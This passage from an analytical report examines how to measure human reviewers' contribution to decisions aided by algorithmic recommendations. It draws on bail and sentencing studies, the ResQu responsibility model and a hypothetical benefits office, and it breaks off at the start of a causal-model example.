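The immediate effect is the change when a reviewer first gets the tool, here a gain of 4 points (84 − 80). The habituation effect is the change as the reviewer gets used to it, a loss of 6 (78 − 84). The global effect is the sum of the two, a loss of 2 (78 − 80), and it is what an office most needs to know when deciding whether to adopt the tool. The skilling effect is the change in the reviewer's own ability, measured by taking the tool away. Here it is also a loss of 6 (74 − 80), which Wang and Baiocchi would call deskilling.

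A trial like Dane County's could give the wrong answer in this office. If a reviewer who sees the tool in half of all cases ends up halfway between the two histories, accuracy would be 81% with the tool and 77% without it. The trial would show a 4-point gain from a tool that lowers accuracy by 2 points when everyone uses it all the time. Part of that gain would arise because the tool had made the reviewer's unaided work worse.

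Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it on different dates. Comparing these groups at the same moment gives unbiased estimates of all four effects. The estimates are less precise, though, because each one draws on only some of the reviewers and the same reviewer's decisions tend to be similar.

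This design needs a good number of reviewers, and their example has 20. Dane County had one commissioner hearing nearly all the cases. The county could have given him the tool in some months and withheld it in others, but during the trial it was also changing its drug-testing rules and adding text reminders of court dates, so a comparison over time would have mixed the tool's effect with the effects of those changes. Few other trials have dealt with repeated exposure either. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance did so in some way.

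### The three reviewers in a randomised trial

Suppose the benefits office runs its own version of the Dane County trial, hiding the recommendation on a random half of the files. As before, the copier and the random overrider toss a coin when they see no recommendation, and the table includes the guesser.

| Reviewer | Agrees with the AI when its recommendation is hidden | Agrees when it is shown | Correct when hidden | Correct when shown |
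|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 50% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Random overrider | 50% | 92% | 50% | 83.6% |
| Independent reviewer | 92% | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Guesser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four approve about half of the applications whether or not they see the recommendation, so the average of D(1) − D(0) is zero for each of them. For the independent reviewer, the difference is zero on every file. For the copier, the recommendation reverses half of all decisions, but the reversals cancel out, as they did in Dane County. Agreement with the recommendation rises for the copier but not for the independent reviewer. Accuracy distinguishes the independent reviewer from the guesser, whom the AI also doesn't influence.

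The copier's row depends on what the copier does without a recommendation. The coin is only an assumption, and the office could not confirm it from its ordinary records, which contain no decisions made without the AI. A different copier might be able to judge applications but prefer to save the effort when an answer is already on the screen. If this copier matched the independent reviewer when the recommendation was hidden, the copier's accuracy would be 94% without the AI and 90% with it. The two copiers would leave identical records in normal work, even though the AI makes the first more accurate and the second less accurate.

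A copier who had worked with the AI for a year might also learn to predict it, as the commissioner thought he had partly done with the PSA. If the copier could guess the hidden recommendation correctly on 90% of files, showing it would raise agreement from 90% to 100%, instead of from 50%. The AI would then appear to have little influence in the trial, even though the copier was trying to follow it on every file. To avoid this, the office would have to record some decisions before its reviewers first use the tool, or keep a few reviewers who never use it.

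## Randomly assigned judges and how much depends on who decides

The Dane County trial varied the advice, but researchers can also vary who receives it. Many courts already do this unintentionally, because defendants come before whichever judge is on duty. If chance decides who hears each case and every judge sees the same tool's recommendations, the judges face a similar mix of defendants and advice over many cases, so any lasting difference between their results must come from the judges.

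### When the comparison is fair

The benefits office could compare two caseworkers this way if a rota gave them files in order of arrival. If the manager instead gave the harder files to the more experienced caseworker, that person could make more errors and still be better at the job. The office can use any method of sharing out files that has nothing to do with what is in them, so it doesn't need a formal lottery. Researchers call this as-good-as-random assignment.

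Researchers check that assignment is random by testing whether the reviewer's name predicts anything about the files. If one caseworker's applicants are older or poorer than another's by more than chance would explain, the files were not assigned at random. Assignment is often random only within a shift, and Saturday night's arrests differ from Tuesday morning's, so researchers compare judges who worked similar shifts. The check covers only what is on record, so it would miss a caseworker who swaps rude applicants' files with a colleague.

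The reviewers also have to use the same version of the tool, or differences between people get mixed up with differences between versions. Finally, researchers usually assume that a reviewer affects later events only through the decision being studied. If a judge releases someone and also orders drug treatment, a researcher who looks only at the release may credit the judge with spotting a safe defendant, even if the treatment prevented a new crime.

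### Sixty-two bail judges with the same tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a working paper later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, applies this design to bail in a large mid-Atlantic city. It covers 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020, when the city suspended its risk tool because of the pandemic. The court ran day and night, with judges on a rota. Within the same shifts and periods, the judge assigned to a case was unrelated to every defendant characteristic in the data.

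The tool was a points formula that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins. The judges saw a report with the scores, the recommendation and facts the formula ignored, such as details of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. They generally decided from this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

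Angelova and colleagues counted an override whenever what happened to the defendant differed from the recommendation. A defendant who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail therefore counted as detained, even if the judge expected them to pay. By this measure, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A judge can override for two quite different reasons. She may want to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did, or she may disagree with the tool about which people are risky. A strict judge who detains extra people in exactly the order of their scores has only moved the cut-off. To isolate disagreement about who is risky, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

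gap = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A positive gap means the judge did worse.

As in Dane County, outcomes are missing for the people who stayed in jail, but random assignment to many judges helps to estimate what those outcomes would have been. Each judge saw a random sample of the people at or below a given score, so the average risk in this group was the same for every judge. Suppose one judge released 80% of the group and had a misconduct rate of 12%, and another released 90% and had a rate of 13%. Extending the line through these two points to 100% gives an estimated rate of 14% if the whole group had gone free. Angelova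 and colleagues fitted such a line through the judges' results at each of a range of score cut-offs. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so most of the lines did not have to be extended far.

By this method, if the algorithm had released just over 80% of defendants, 13.8% of those released would have missed court or had a new arrest. The judges released 83%, and 15.9% of those people missed court or had a new arrest. The average gap between a judge and the algorithm was 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5). After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

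They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40%. They add that releasing everyone could have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants to an estimated 14.7%. But the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again would have risen from about 13 to about 15 in every 100.

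Without random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all badly. When Angelova and colleagues extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst and best cases beyond that point, the share was still at least 87%. It was also similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent crime. The weaker judges did not seem to be sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release.

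These results make the Dane County trial harder to generalise from. Its commissioner imposed less needless cash bail than the formula would have, but he heard nearly all the cases. A one-judge trial in the mid-Atlantic city might have shown that people improve on the algorithm's decisions or make them worse, depending on which judge took part.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the "low-skill" group if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge had done worse than the algorithm, and in the "high-skill" group otherwise. The high-skill group can therefore include a judge with an 80% chance of having done worse. Still, its misconduct rate was on average 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

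The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same scores and for similar-looking defendants. An auditor with only the override rates could not have told them apart, just as in the benefits office. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, although the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate.

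The difference seems to lie in how judges used information that the formula lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the formula's inputs, then worked out how the judges would have done if they had always followed those predictions. The two groups' predicted decisions did about equally well. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones and the other judges' were worse, so what they took from the rest of the file helped the first group and hurt the second.

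For example, the weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. After the weaker judges heard a case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

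Part of the gap may have another explanation. The better judges were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges set cash bail more often. Angelova and colleagues treat this as a sign that the better judges understood defendants' needs. But if supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, some of what looks like skill in choosing whom to release is the effect of what the judges ordered afterwards. That would still be good human influence, but a city could not reproduce it by teaching other judges to release the same defendants.

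### Three ways to measure the difference a person makes

An organisation that assigns cases at random can measure how much depends on the reviewer in three ways, which need different data.

| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Spread of approval rates | Each decision and the name of the reviewer |
| Spread of error rates or later outcomes | The same, plus the right answers or a record of what happened next |
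| Share of files that a second reviewer would decide differently | Two separate decisions on each of a sample of files |

The spread of approval rates is the cheapest to calculate. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rates ran from just over 70% to more than 95%. It also puts limits on the share of cases that would change with a different judge. If two reviewers approve shares p and q of the same files, then

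|p − q| ≤ share decided differently ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

If one judge would release 70% of defendants and another would release 95% of the same defendants, they must disagree about 25% to 35% of them. But if both would release 50%, they could disagree about anywhere from none of the defendants to all of them, so their release rates don't show how often they disagree.

Measuring the third share directly requires sending the same file to two people who both see the AI's recommendation but not each other's decision. This method doesn't require knowing the right answers, and it works however the office normally assigns its files, as long as the sample is representative. It takes a second reviewer's time. It can also reveal a lot of disagreement, as it did among the evaluators in the Ghana hiring experiment.

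Suppose now that the benefits office's three reviewers each handle 1,000 files from the rota, with the same mix of files as before. Each approves 500, so the spread of approval rates is zero. The table also gives the gap that Angelova and colleagues calculate, using the share of approved applicants who did not qualify.

| Reviewer | Approvals | Errors | Approved applicants who did not qualify | Gap from the AI at the same approval rate |
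|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 500 | 100 | 10% | 0 points |
| Random overrider | 500 | 164 | 16.4% | +6.4 points |
| Independent reviewer | 500 | 60 | 6% | −4 points |

Both error rates and gaps separate the three. The gap is easier to measure because the office needs to find out only what happened with the people it approved, as long as it can estimate the AI's rate from the other reviewers' files. But a gap of zero does not prove copying, because a reviewer who corrects 20 of the AI's errors and makes 20 new ones in the same proportions would have the same gap as the copier.

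Counting the decisions that change when one person replaces another gives a different ranking. Replacing the copier with either of the others changes 80 decisions, but replacing the random overrider with the independent reviewer changes about 147, because the two seldom override the same files. Two random overriders would also disagree on about 147 files, more than the 80 on which the copier and the independent reviewer disagree.

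### Judges who depart from the tool in the same way

The spread between reviewers measures how much depends on which person decides. It can be zero even if having a person decide matters a great deal. For example, two independent reviewers with the same training might reach the same decision on all 1,000 files, so swapping one for the other would change nothing. But replacing either reviewer with someone who always copies the AI's recommendation would still change 80 decisions.

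Something like this seems to have happened in Virginia, where judges see a risk score when they sentence some people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. The state introduced the score in 2002 to identify the lowest-risk quarter of those facing jail or prison, and recommended probation or a shorter sentence for them. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges changed their sentencing in response, but that the tool did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety.

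The tool influenced sentences. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that people who narrowly missed the cut-off for a leniency recommendation received sentences about 23% longer than those who narrowly met it. But judges followed only 44% of these recommendations, and one judge, asked about the tool in a survey, compared it to going to psychics.

The tool gives a lot of weight to age because young people reoffend more often. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison add only nine. Judges tend to treat youth as a reason for leniency, and they kept doing so after the tool was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the chance of imprisonment for people under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed the tool in every case.

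If nearly all judges are lenient towards the young, comparing one judge with another would miss most of those 11 points. There are signs that they are, since even the judges whose sentences responded most to the tool punished young people less than it implied. In their online appendix (2023), Stevenson and Doleac also find that young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same judge, score and guideline sentence. Whether this leniency improved decisions depends on what sentencing is for, because it releases some people who are likely to reoffend but who many would say are less to blame.

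Shared habits can also be plainly bad. In the same comparison, Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants. If every judge had this tendency to the same degree, it would create no spread between judges, and an audit of the spread would miss it. Researchers can detect the leniency and the racial gap only by comparing judges with the tool, or defendants with each other.

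The spread between judges in Virginia is also hard to interpret because cases were not randomly assigned. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders from jail or prison and the most lenient almost 70%. But outside the large counties, one judge often hears all the cases, so a difference between judges may be a difference between counties, for example in how prosecutors bargain or whether there is a treatment programme. About 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible had no score, so the judges did not have the same advice either.

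Those figures cover only the period after the tool was introduced, so we can't tell from them whether it made judges' decisions more alike. Researchers would also need to know how much judges' decisions differed before, ideally in a court that assigns cases randomly. A smaller difference afterward would suggest that the tool now determined some of what used to depend on the judge. But a tool can also increase the difference if lenient judges follow its recommendations for leniency and strict judges ignore them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call for more research into how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to AI advice.

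A decision may also depend little on either the AI or the person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random, on each of 19,545 applications. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For these applicants, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with an effect of 1.1 points, which would not be trivial when about 4% of these applicants got in. The officers were clearly not copying the score, but the decision may still have depended little on which officer read the file, because officers who all apply the university's priorities in the same way might admit the same people. The university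 could test this by giving some files to two officers.

### Telling judgment from noise

Some of the spread between reviewers is chance. In the mid-Atlantic city, the misconduct rate was 6.6 points higher for a judge at the 90th percentile than for one at the 10th. The average judge released about 500 people, few enough that luck could move the rate by 1.6 points in either direction. Equally skilled judges with that caseload would differ by about 4 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Removing this chance variation leaves a real difference of roughly 5 points (the calculation subtracts variances, not the percentile gaps themselves).

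Angelova and colleagues tested whether the differences lasted by splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who appeared to be 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But a lasting difference does not show that a judge was exercising judgment, because the random overrider would also be about 6 points worse than the AI in every batch of files.

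The benefits office could detect the random overrider by resubmitting files some weeks later with the names changed. The independent reviewer should usually reach the same decision, while the random overrider would change about 15% of their decisions. Decisions can also change for reasons other than chance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little. The same judge might have decided the same file differently in another month, for a reason unrelated to the defendant.

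Another approach is to test whether a reviewer's decisions contain information that the AI lacks. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) did this with academic advisors at Georgia State University, who had a tool that predicted which students were at risk. They compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm and checked whether the advisors' actions were related to how the students later did. They estimate that about two in three of the advisors' interventions were plausibly targeted using information missing from the algorithm's data, such as a student's money troubles or career plans.

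Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it. An advisor who sent students to tutoring at random would also pass if the tutoring worked, because the students who went would do better than those who did not.

The benefits office wouldn't have this problem, since approving an application does not change whether the applicant qualifies. Of the 500 applicants the AI recommends approving, 50 do not qualify. The independent reviewer refuses 40 of the 500, and 30 of those 40 do not qualify, compared with 20 of the 460 approved. The random overrider also refuses about 40, but only about four of them do not qualify, about the same one-in-ten rate as among the applicants the overrider approves. The copier refuses none, so there are no refusals to compare with approvals.

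## The ResQu model of the human share in an outcome

Comparing reviewers requires having several of them, and checking their decisions requires known correct answers. An office with neither usually still has a log of what the AI recommended and what the reviewer decided. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to turn such a log into a single figure for the human share of the outcome. The paper calls this share causal responsibility, meaning what a person contributes to the outcome rather than the duties in their job description.

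### Uncertainty in bits

The figure rests on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody needs to look. For two possible results with probabilities p and 1 − p,

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − p)

A bent coin that lands heads 92% of the time has an entropy of 0.11 + 0.29 = 0.40 bits. It surprises people occasionally, but much less often than a fair coin does.

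Learning one thing can reduce the uncertainty about another. An outsider who knows only that a caseworker approves half of all files faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the next decision. If the caseworker always follows the AI, that uncertainty falls to 0 as soon as the outsider sees the recommendation. Douer and Meyer's definition compares the two amounts:

Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y<sub>1</sub>…Y<sub>m</sub>, Y<sub>a</sub>, Y<sub>s</sub>) / H(Z)

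Z is the action finally taken. The Ys are the system's part: its measurements (Y<sub>1</sub> to Y<sub>m</sub>), its analysis of them (Y<sub>a</sub>) and the action it selects (Y<sub>s</sub>). The slash inside the brackets means "given", and the one outside means division. The human share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the system's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. It is 0 if the system's part determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is unrelated to anything the system did. When the system only issues a recommendation Y and the person chooses the action X, the formula simplifies to H(X / Y) / H(X).

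Any part of the outcome that the system does not explain counts as human. This works because Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise.

The human share is a share of uncertainty, so it can be much larger than the fraction of cases in which a person overrides the recommendation. If the recommendations split evenly between yes and no, a person who overrides 1% of the yes recommendations and 1% of the no recommendations has a human share of 8%, and one who overrides 8% of each has a human share of 40%.

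### A weapon operator and a better machine

The paper applies the model to a weapon system that spots objects, classifies each as a target or a harmless object, and leaves a human operator to decide whether to fire. The operator and the machine use different properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and neither is always right.

Douer and Meyer use a number called detection sensitivity to describe how well the person and the AI can each tell targets from harmless objects. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between typical targets and typical harmless objects on the scale the observer sees. An observer with a sensitivity of 0 is guessing. With a cut-off halfway between the two kinds of object, a sensitivity of 1 gives about 69% correct answers and a sensitivity of 2.3 gives about 87%.

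In the ResQu model, the operator is perfectly rational and knows how well the machine tells targets from harmless objects. When the machine classifies an object as a target, the operator considers it more likely to be one and needs less evidence to fire. When the machine classifies it as harmless, the operator needs more. The operator therefore has two cut-offs for how strong the evidence must be, and the better the machine, the further apart they are. With a good enough machine, almost nothing the operator sees is strong enough to make them act against its classification. Knowing the machine's output is then enough to predict the action, and the human share approaches 0.

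Under these assumptions, Douer and Meyer prove that the human share always falls as the machine improves and rises as the operator improves. In their numerical example, where 20% of objects are targets, the operator's share is below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and close to 0 when it is three times as sensitive. If the machine is less than a third as sensitive, the operator is almost fully responsible. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their opinion.

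The human share also depends on whether the operator and the designers have the same priorities. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is under 10% if both demand similar evidence before firing, but rises to 40–50% if one demands more than ten times as much as the other. An operator who is much more concerned about killing civilians than the designers were has good reason to depart from the recommendations of even an excellent machine.

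The model gives the same human share whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator stops it. Baum and Laux treat these as different in kind. They disagree because the model leaves out time and assumes that the operator makes a choice about every object, so it cannot represent an operator who has left the room.

### Students as quality inspectors

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments that tested whether people behave like the rational operator. In the first, 60 students played a quality inspector. Each saw rectangles on a screen and had to reject those from a batch of defective items, which were longer on average than intact ones. A light beside the rectangle turned red if a classification system labeled the item defective and green otherwise.

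The researchers set the students' ability by changing how much the two sets of lengths overlapped, which gave half the students a sensitivity of 1 and the other half 2.3. Every student worked through 100 items with a system of sensitivity 1 and 100 with a system of sensitivity 2.3. The first 50 items with each system were mostly for practice.

They then compared three figures. The theoretical share is the formula applied to a perfectly rational user. The measured share is the formula applied to what the students did. Felt responsibility is the students' own rating of their contribution, from 1 to 7.

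| Student | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker | Stronger | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger | Stronger | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theory predicted the pattern well, but was far off for weaker students with the stronger system. The formulas imply that a rational student in that position would go against the light on about 1.6% of items, or less than once in a block of 50. The real students went against it much more often. As a result, they were worse at telling defective items from intact ones than the system was by itself, so they would have done better to copy the light.

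The second experiment paired 30 weaker students with two systems of equal sensitivity but different cut-offs. The first system's cut-off suited the students' payoffs. The second system caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The theoretical human share was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, while the measured share was 43% and 85%.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the weaker student's task with 30 pairs, in which one student worked and the other watched. The measured human shares were 81% with the weaker system and 49% with the stronger one, against the same predictions of 69% and 12%. The published response rates imply that students went against the stronger system on about 15% of items and got about 81% right. Copying the system would have got 87%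 right, so a larger human share went with worse decisions.

Across the six conditions of the first two experiments, the correlation between theoretical and measured shares was 0.98. The theory therefore predicted well which set-up leaves more to the person, but it was less accurate about how much. In all three experiments, the weaker students' share with the stronger system was about four times the theoretical value. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, because the students moved their cut-offs too little in response to the light. Some of it could also be carelessness, since a student who clicks the wrong button adds uncertainty that the light does not explain, and the formula counts it as a human contribution.

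Students' ratings of their own contribution rose and fell with the measured share. But a further analysis suggests that the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on the students' actual contribution, so asking reviewers how much they decide is a poor substitute for measuring it. In the third experiment, observers saw less difference between working with a good system and a poor one than the workers did. A manager watching a reviewer may make the same mistake and give the reviewer too much credit or blame for decisions that mostly followed the AI.

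The participants were mostly engineering students, who learned after each item whether they had been right. Caseworkers rarely get such feedback, and without it they may be even worse at judging when to follow the AI.

### The three reviewers in the log

The benefits office can apply the formula to its log without knowing the right answers. The AI recommends approval for half of the applications and each reviewer approves about half, so the total uncertainty about a decision is 1 bit for every reviewer. The reviewers differ only in how much of that uncertainty remains once one knows the recommendation.

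The copier leaves 0 bits of uncertainty, so the share is 0 / 1 = 0. The random overrider reverses 8% of each kind of recommendation, like the bent coin, which leaves 0.40 bits and a share of 0.40 / 1 = 0.40. The independent reviewer departs from 40 of the 500 recommendations to approve and 40 of the 500 to refuse, which is also 8% of each, so the share is again 0.40. The guesser leaves the full bit, so the share is 1 / 1 = 1.

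| Reviewer | Uncertainty left | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 bits | 0 | 900 |
| Random overrider | 0.40 bits | 0.40 | 836 |
| Independent reviewer | 0.40 bits | 0.40 | 940 |
| Guesser | 1 bit | 1 | 500 |

When applied to observed decisions, the measure does not distinguish random choices from judgment. In an office like this one, it is the override rate on a different scale, and someone who decides at random without opening a file gets the top score. A caseworker who reads every file and always agrees with the AI scores 0, the same as one who copies its recommendations without reading.

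The independent reviewer's share of 0.40 also leaves 60% of the outcome to the AI, even though the AI has no influence on this reviewer's decisions. The formula gives this result because the two usually reach the same answer. It measures how well the recommendation predicts the decision, and a recommendation can predict a decision without causing it.

*Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) proposes a measure for AI-written text that starts from the human input instead. It defines the human contribution as the information that the human input provides about the output, divided by the total information in the output. If the office recorded first judgments and treated them as the human input, the independent reviewer would score 1 on average, but the guesser would also score 1. The copier and the random overrider would score 0, because their final decisions don't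 depend on their initial coin tosses.

### What a rational user would do

Douer and Meyer's theoretical share avoids the noise problem because it does not use the log of decisions. It assumes a user who knows the system's accuracy and makes the best use of both the recommendation and their own information. Such a user departs from a recommendation only when there is evidence against it, so any uncertainty about their choice that remains once the recommendation is known reflects judgment.

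The random overrider has no information about any application, so a rational person in that position would always follow an AI that is right 90% of the time. The theoretical share is therefore 0, against a measured 0.40. For a reviewer who is right 94% of the time without help, the same formulas give a theoretical share of about 0.44, close to the independent reviewer's measured 0.40. Comparing the theoretical and measured shares therefore separates these reviewers. It would also identify a copier who could judge applications well but prefers to save effort, since that person's theoretical share would be 0.44 and measured share 0.

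The office has to know how good each reviewer is without the AI, which requires a test with known right answers. The log had seemed to make such a test unnecessary. Even a match between the two figures doesn't prove that the reviewer is using judgment, since a capable reviewer who reversed 9% of recommendations at random would also have a measured share of about 0.44.

The 0.44 also depends on the assumption that the reviewer and the AI have unrelated information. That assumption fails in the benefits office, where the two tend to err on the same applications. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around this overlap. In the model, the effect of AI assistance depends on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows and on how well the person uses it. The paper concentrates on people who treat the AI's recommendation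 as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts they already know, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and co-authors did.

### Judging one past decision

After an accident or a large loss, an inquiry examines one decision, not an average over many. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, begin with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own systems. The chief executive resigned, and Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they disregard a warning and something goes wrong.

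For repeated work, they apply the original formula to the record of past decisions. A single event has no distribution of outcomes and therefore no entropy, so they propose two other measures for it.

The ResQu model measures the human share of the information behind the decision. This requires three estimates of the probability that the warning is right: one based on the system alone, one on the person's own observation alone, and one on both together.

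human share = D(both, system) / [D(both, system) + D(both, person)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical estimates and 1 for estimates that do not overlap. If the combined estimate is far from the system's and close to the person's, most of the information came from the person.

In the paper's example, real problems make up 20% of cases. The system issues a warning, which alone raises the probability of a problem to 72%. The person sees strong evidence that nothing is wrong, which alone would put it at 1%. Together they give 8%. This combined estimate is at a distance of 0.58 from the system's estimate and 0.16 from the person's, so the human share is 79%, even though the person is less accurate than the system on average. The person rejects the warning, which turns out to be right.

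The other measure is how reasonable the action was. A correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed problem costs 20. With an 8% chance of a problem, rejecting the warning is worth 0.08 × (−20) + 0.92 × 10 = 7.6 points on average, and accepting it is worth 0.08 × 10 + 0.92 × (−10) = −8.4. The score compares the chosen action with the best one available:

reasonableness = e<sup>value of the chosen action</sup> / e<sup>value of the best action</sup>

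Rejecting the warning was the best action, so it scores 1, meaning fully reasonable. It ended badly, as 8% of such cases do. Investigators who looked only at the result would have blamed the person for bad luck.

Accepting the warning would have scored almost 0, but the score depends on the scale of the payoffs. If they were 1, −1 and −2 instead of 10, −10 and −20, accepting would score about 0.20. The better action stays the same, but a score between 0 and 1 means little until the investigators agree on that scale.

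These measures can separate the random overrider from the independent reviewer if investigators know what information each had. The random overrider had only the AI's recommendation, so the human share of the information is 0 and the override was unreasonable. But if investigators assumed that the overrider knew everything in the unopened file, they could find a lucky override fully reasonable. Douer and Meyer's calculation uses the information the person had when deciding, which logs seldom record.

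### In charge with little to contribute

Douer and Meyer conclude that a person working with a much better system contributes little to the outcome, even if that person makes the final decision in every case. They therefore call simple demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". Such a person may take the legal blame for results they hardly affected. They add that people who sense how little they contribute may interfere more than they should, or stop trying.

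*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case from an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and the operator flushes a tank that still has milk in it, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production. The operators estimate that their memory of whether a tank is empty is right 90% of the time. But the sensors are so reliable that when a sensor indicates a tank is empty and the operator thinks it is full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%. Checking pays only if that chance is above about 13%, so a rational operator always follows the sensor and the human share is 0.

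The researchers then told five people at the factory a story in which a flush ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The operator thought the worker in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance and quality managers largely agreed. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal because only one person in each role answered.

The supervisor in the story had a point, however, having filled the tank half an hour before the alert. A full tank lasts about four hours, so a worker who knew about the refill would have had much better evidence than a 90% guess, and good reason to check. The zero applies to an operator with average knowledge facing an average alert. Only about one of the roughly 3,900 alerts each month is false, so an operator who caught every false alert would still act almost exactly like one who always obeyed.

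The same is true of any rare veto. If a benefits reviewer follows 999 of 1,000 recommendations and reverses one, the human share is about 1%, whether the reversal saved a family from eviction or corrected a minor error. For a weapon operator, the one reversal could be the refusal to fire on a bus full of civilians. The theoretical model includes how bad each kind of error is, but only because that affects how often a rational person departs from the recommendation. The formula doesn't give more weight to the departures that matter most.

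The model also assumes that the system keeps behaving as it has in the past, and organisations often employ a reviewer in case it doesn't. In the heart-sound trial, a human share calculated from the first ten recordings could not have shown how much depended on the physicians in the last ten, when the AI was always wrong. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times if conditions change, but this would help only after the change had begun to appear in the log. A low average share is a good reason not to blame an operator automatically, but it cannot show how much one person's act mattered to one outcome. Causal models of responsibility address that question.

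## Causal models of responsibility for a single outcome

An applicant whom the benefits office wrongly refuses may want to know whether the person who signed the refusal could have prevented it. A causal model can answer that, unlike Douer and Meyer's average share, because it sets out the steps that led to one outcome. An investigator can change a single step in the model and work out what would have followed.

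### Four steps to a refusal

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from variables earlier in the list. Suppose the office pays people who earn up to £1,000 a month, or up to £1,200 if they care for a relative. An applicant earns £1,100 and has attached a letter showing that she cares for her father. The AI's formula uses her income but not the letter, and her file goes to the copier.

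| Variable | Equation | Value in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's data | Given | Earns £1,100, is a carer |
| AI's recommendation | Approve if income is £1,000 or less | Refuse |
| Copier's decision | Same as the recommendation | Refuse |
| Outcome | Pay if the decision is "approve" | No payment |

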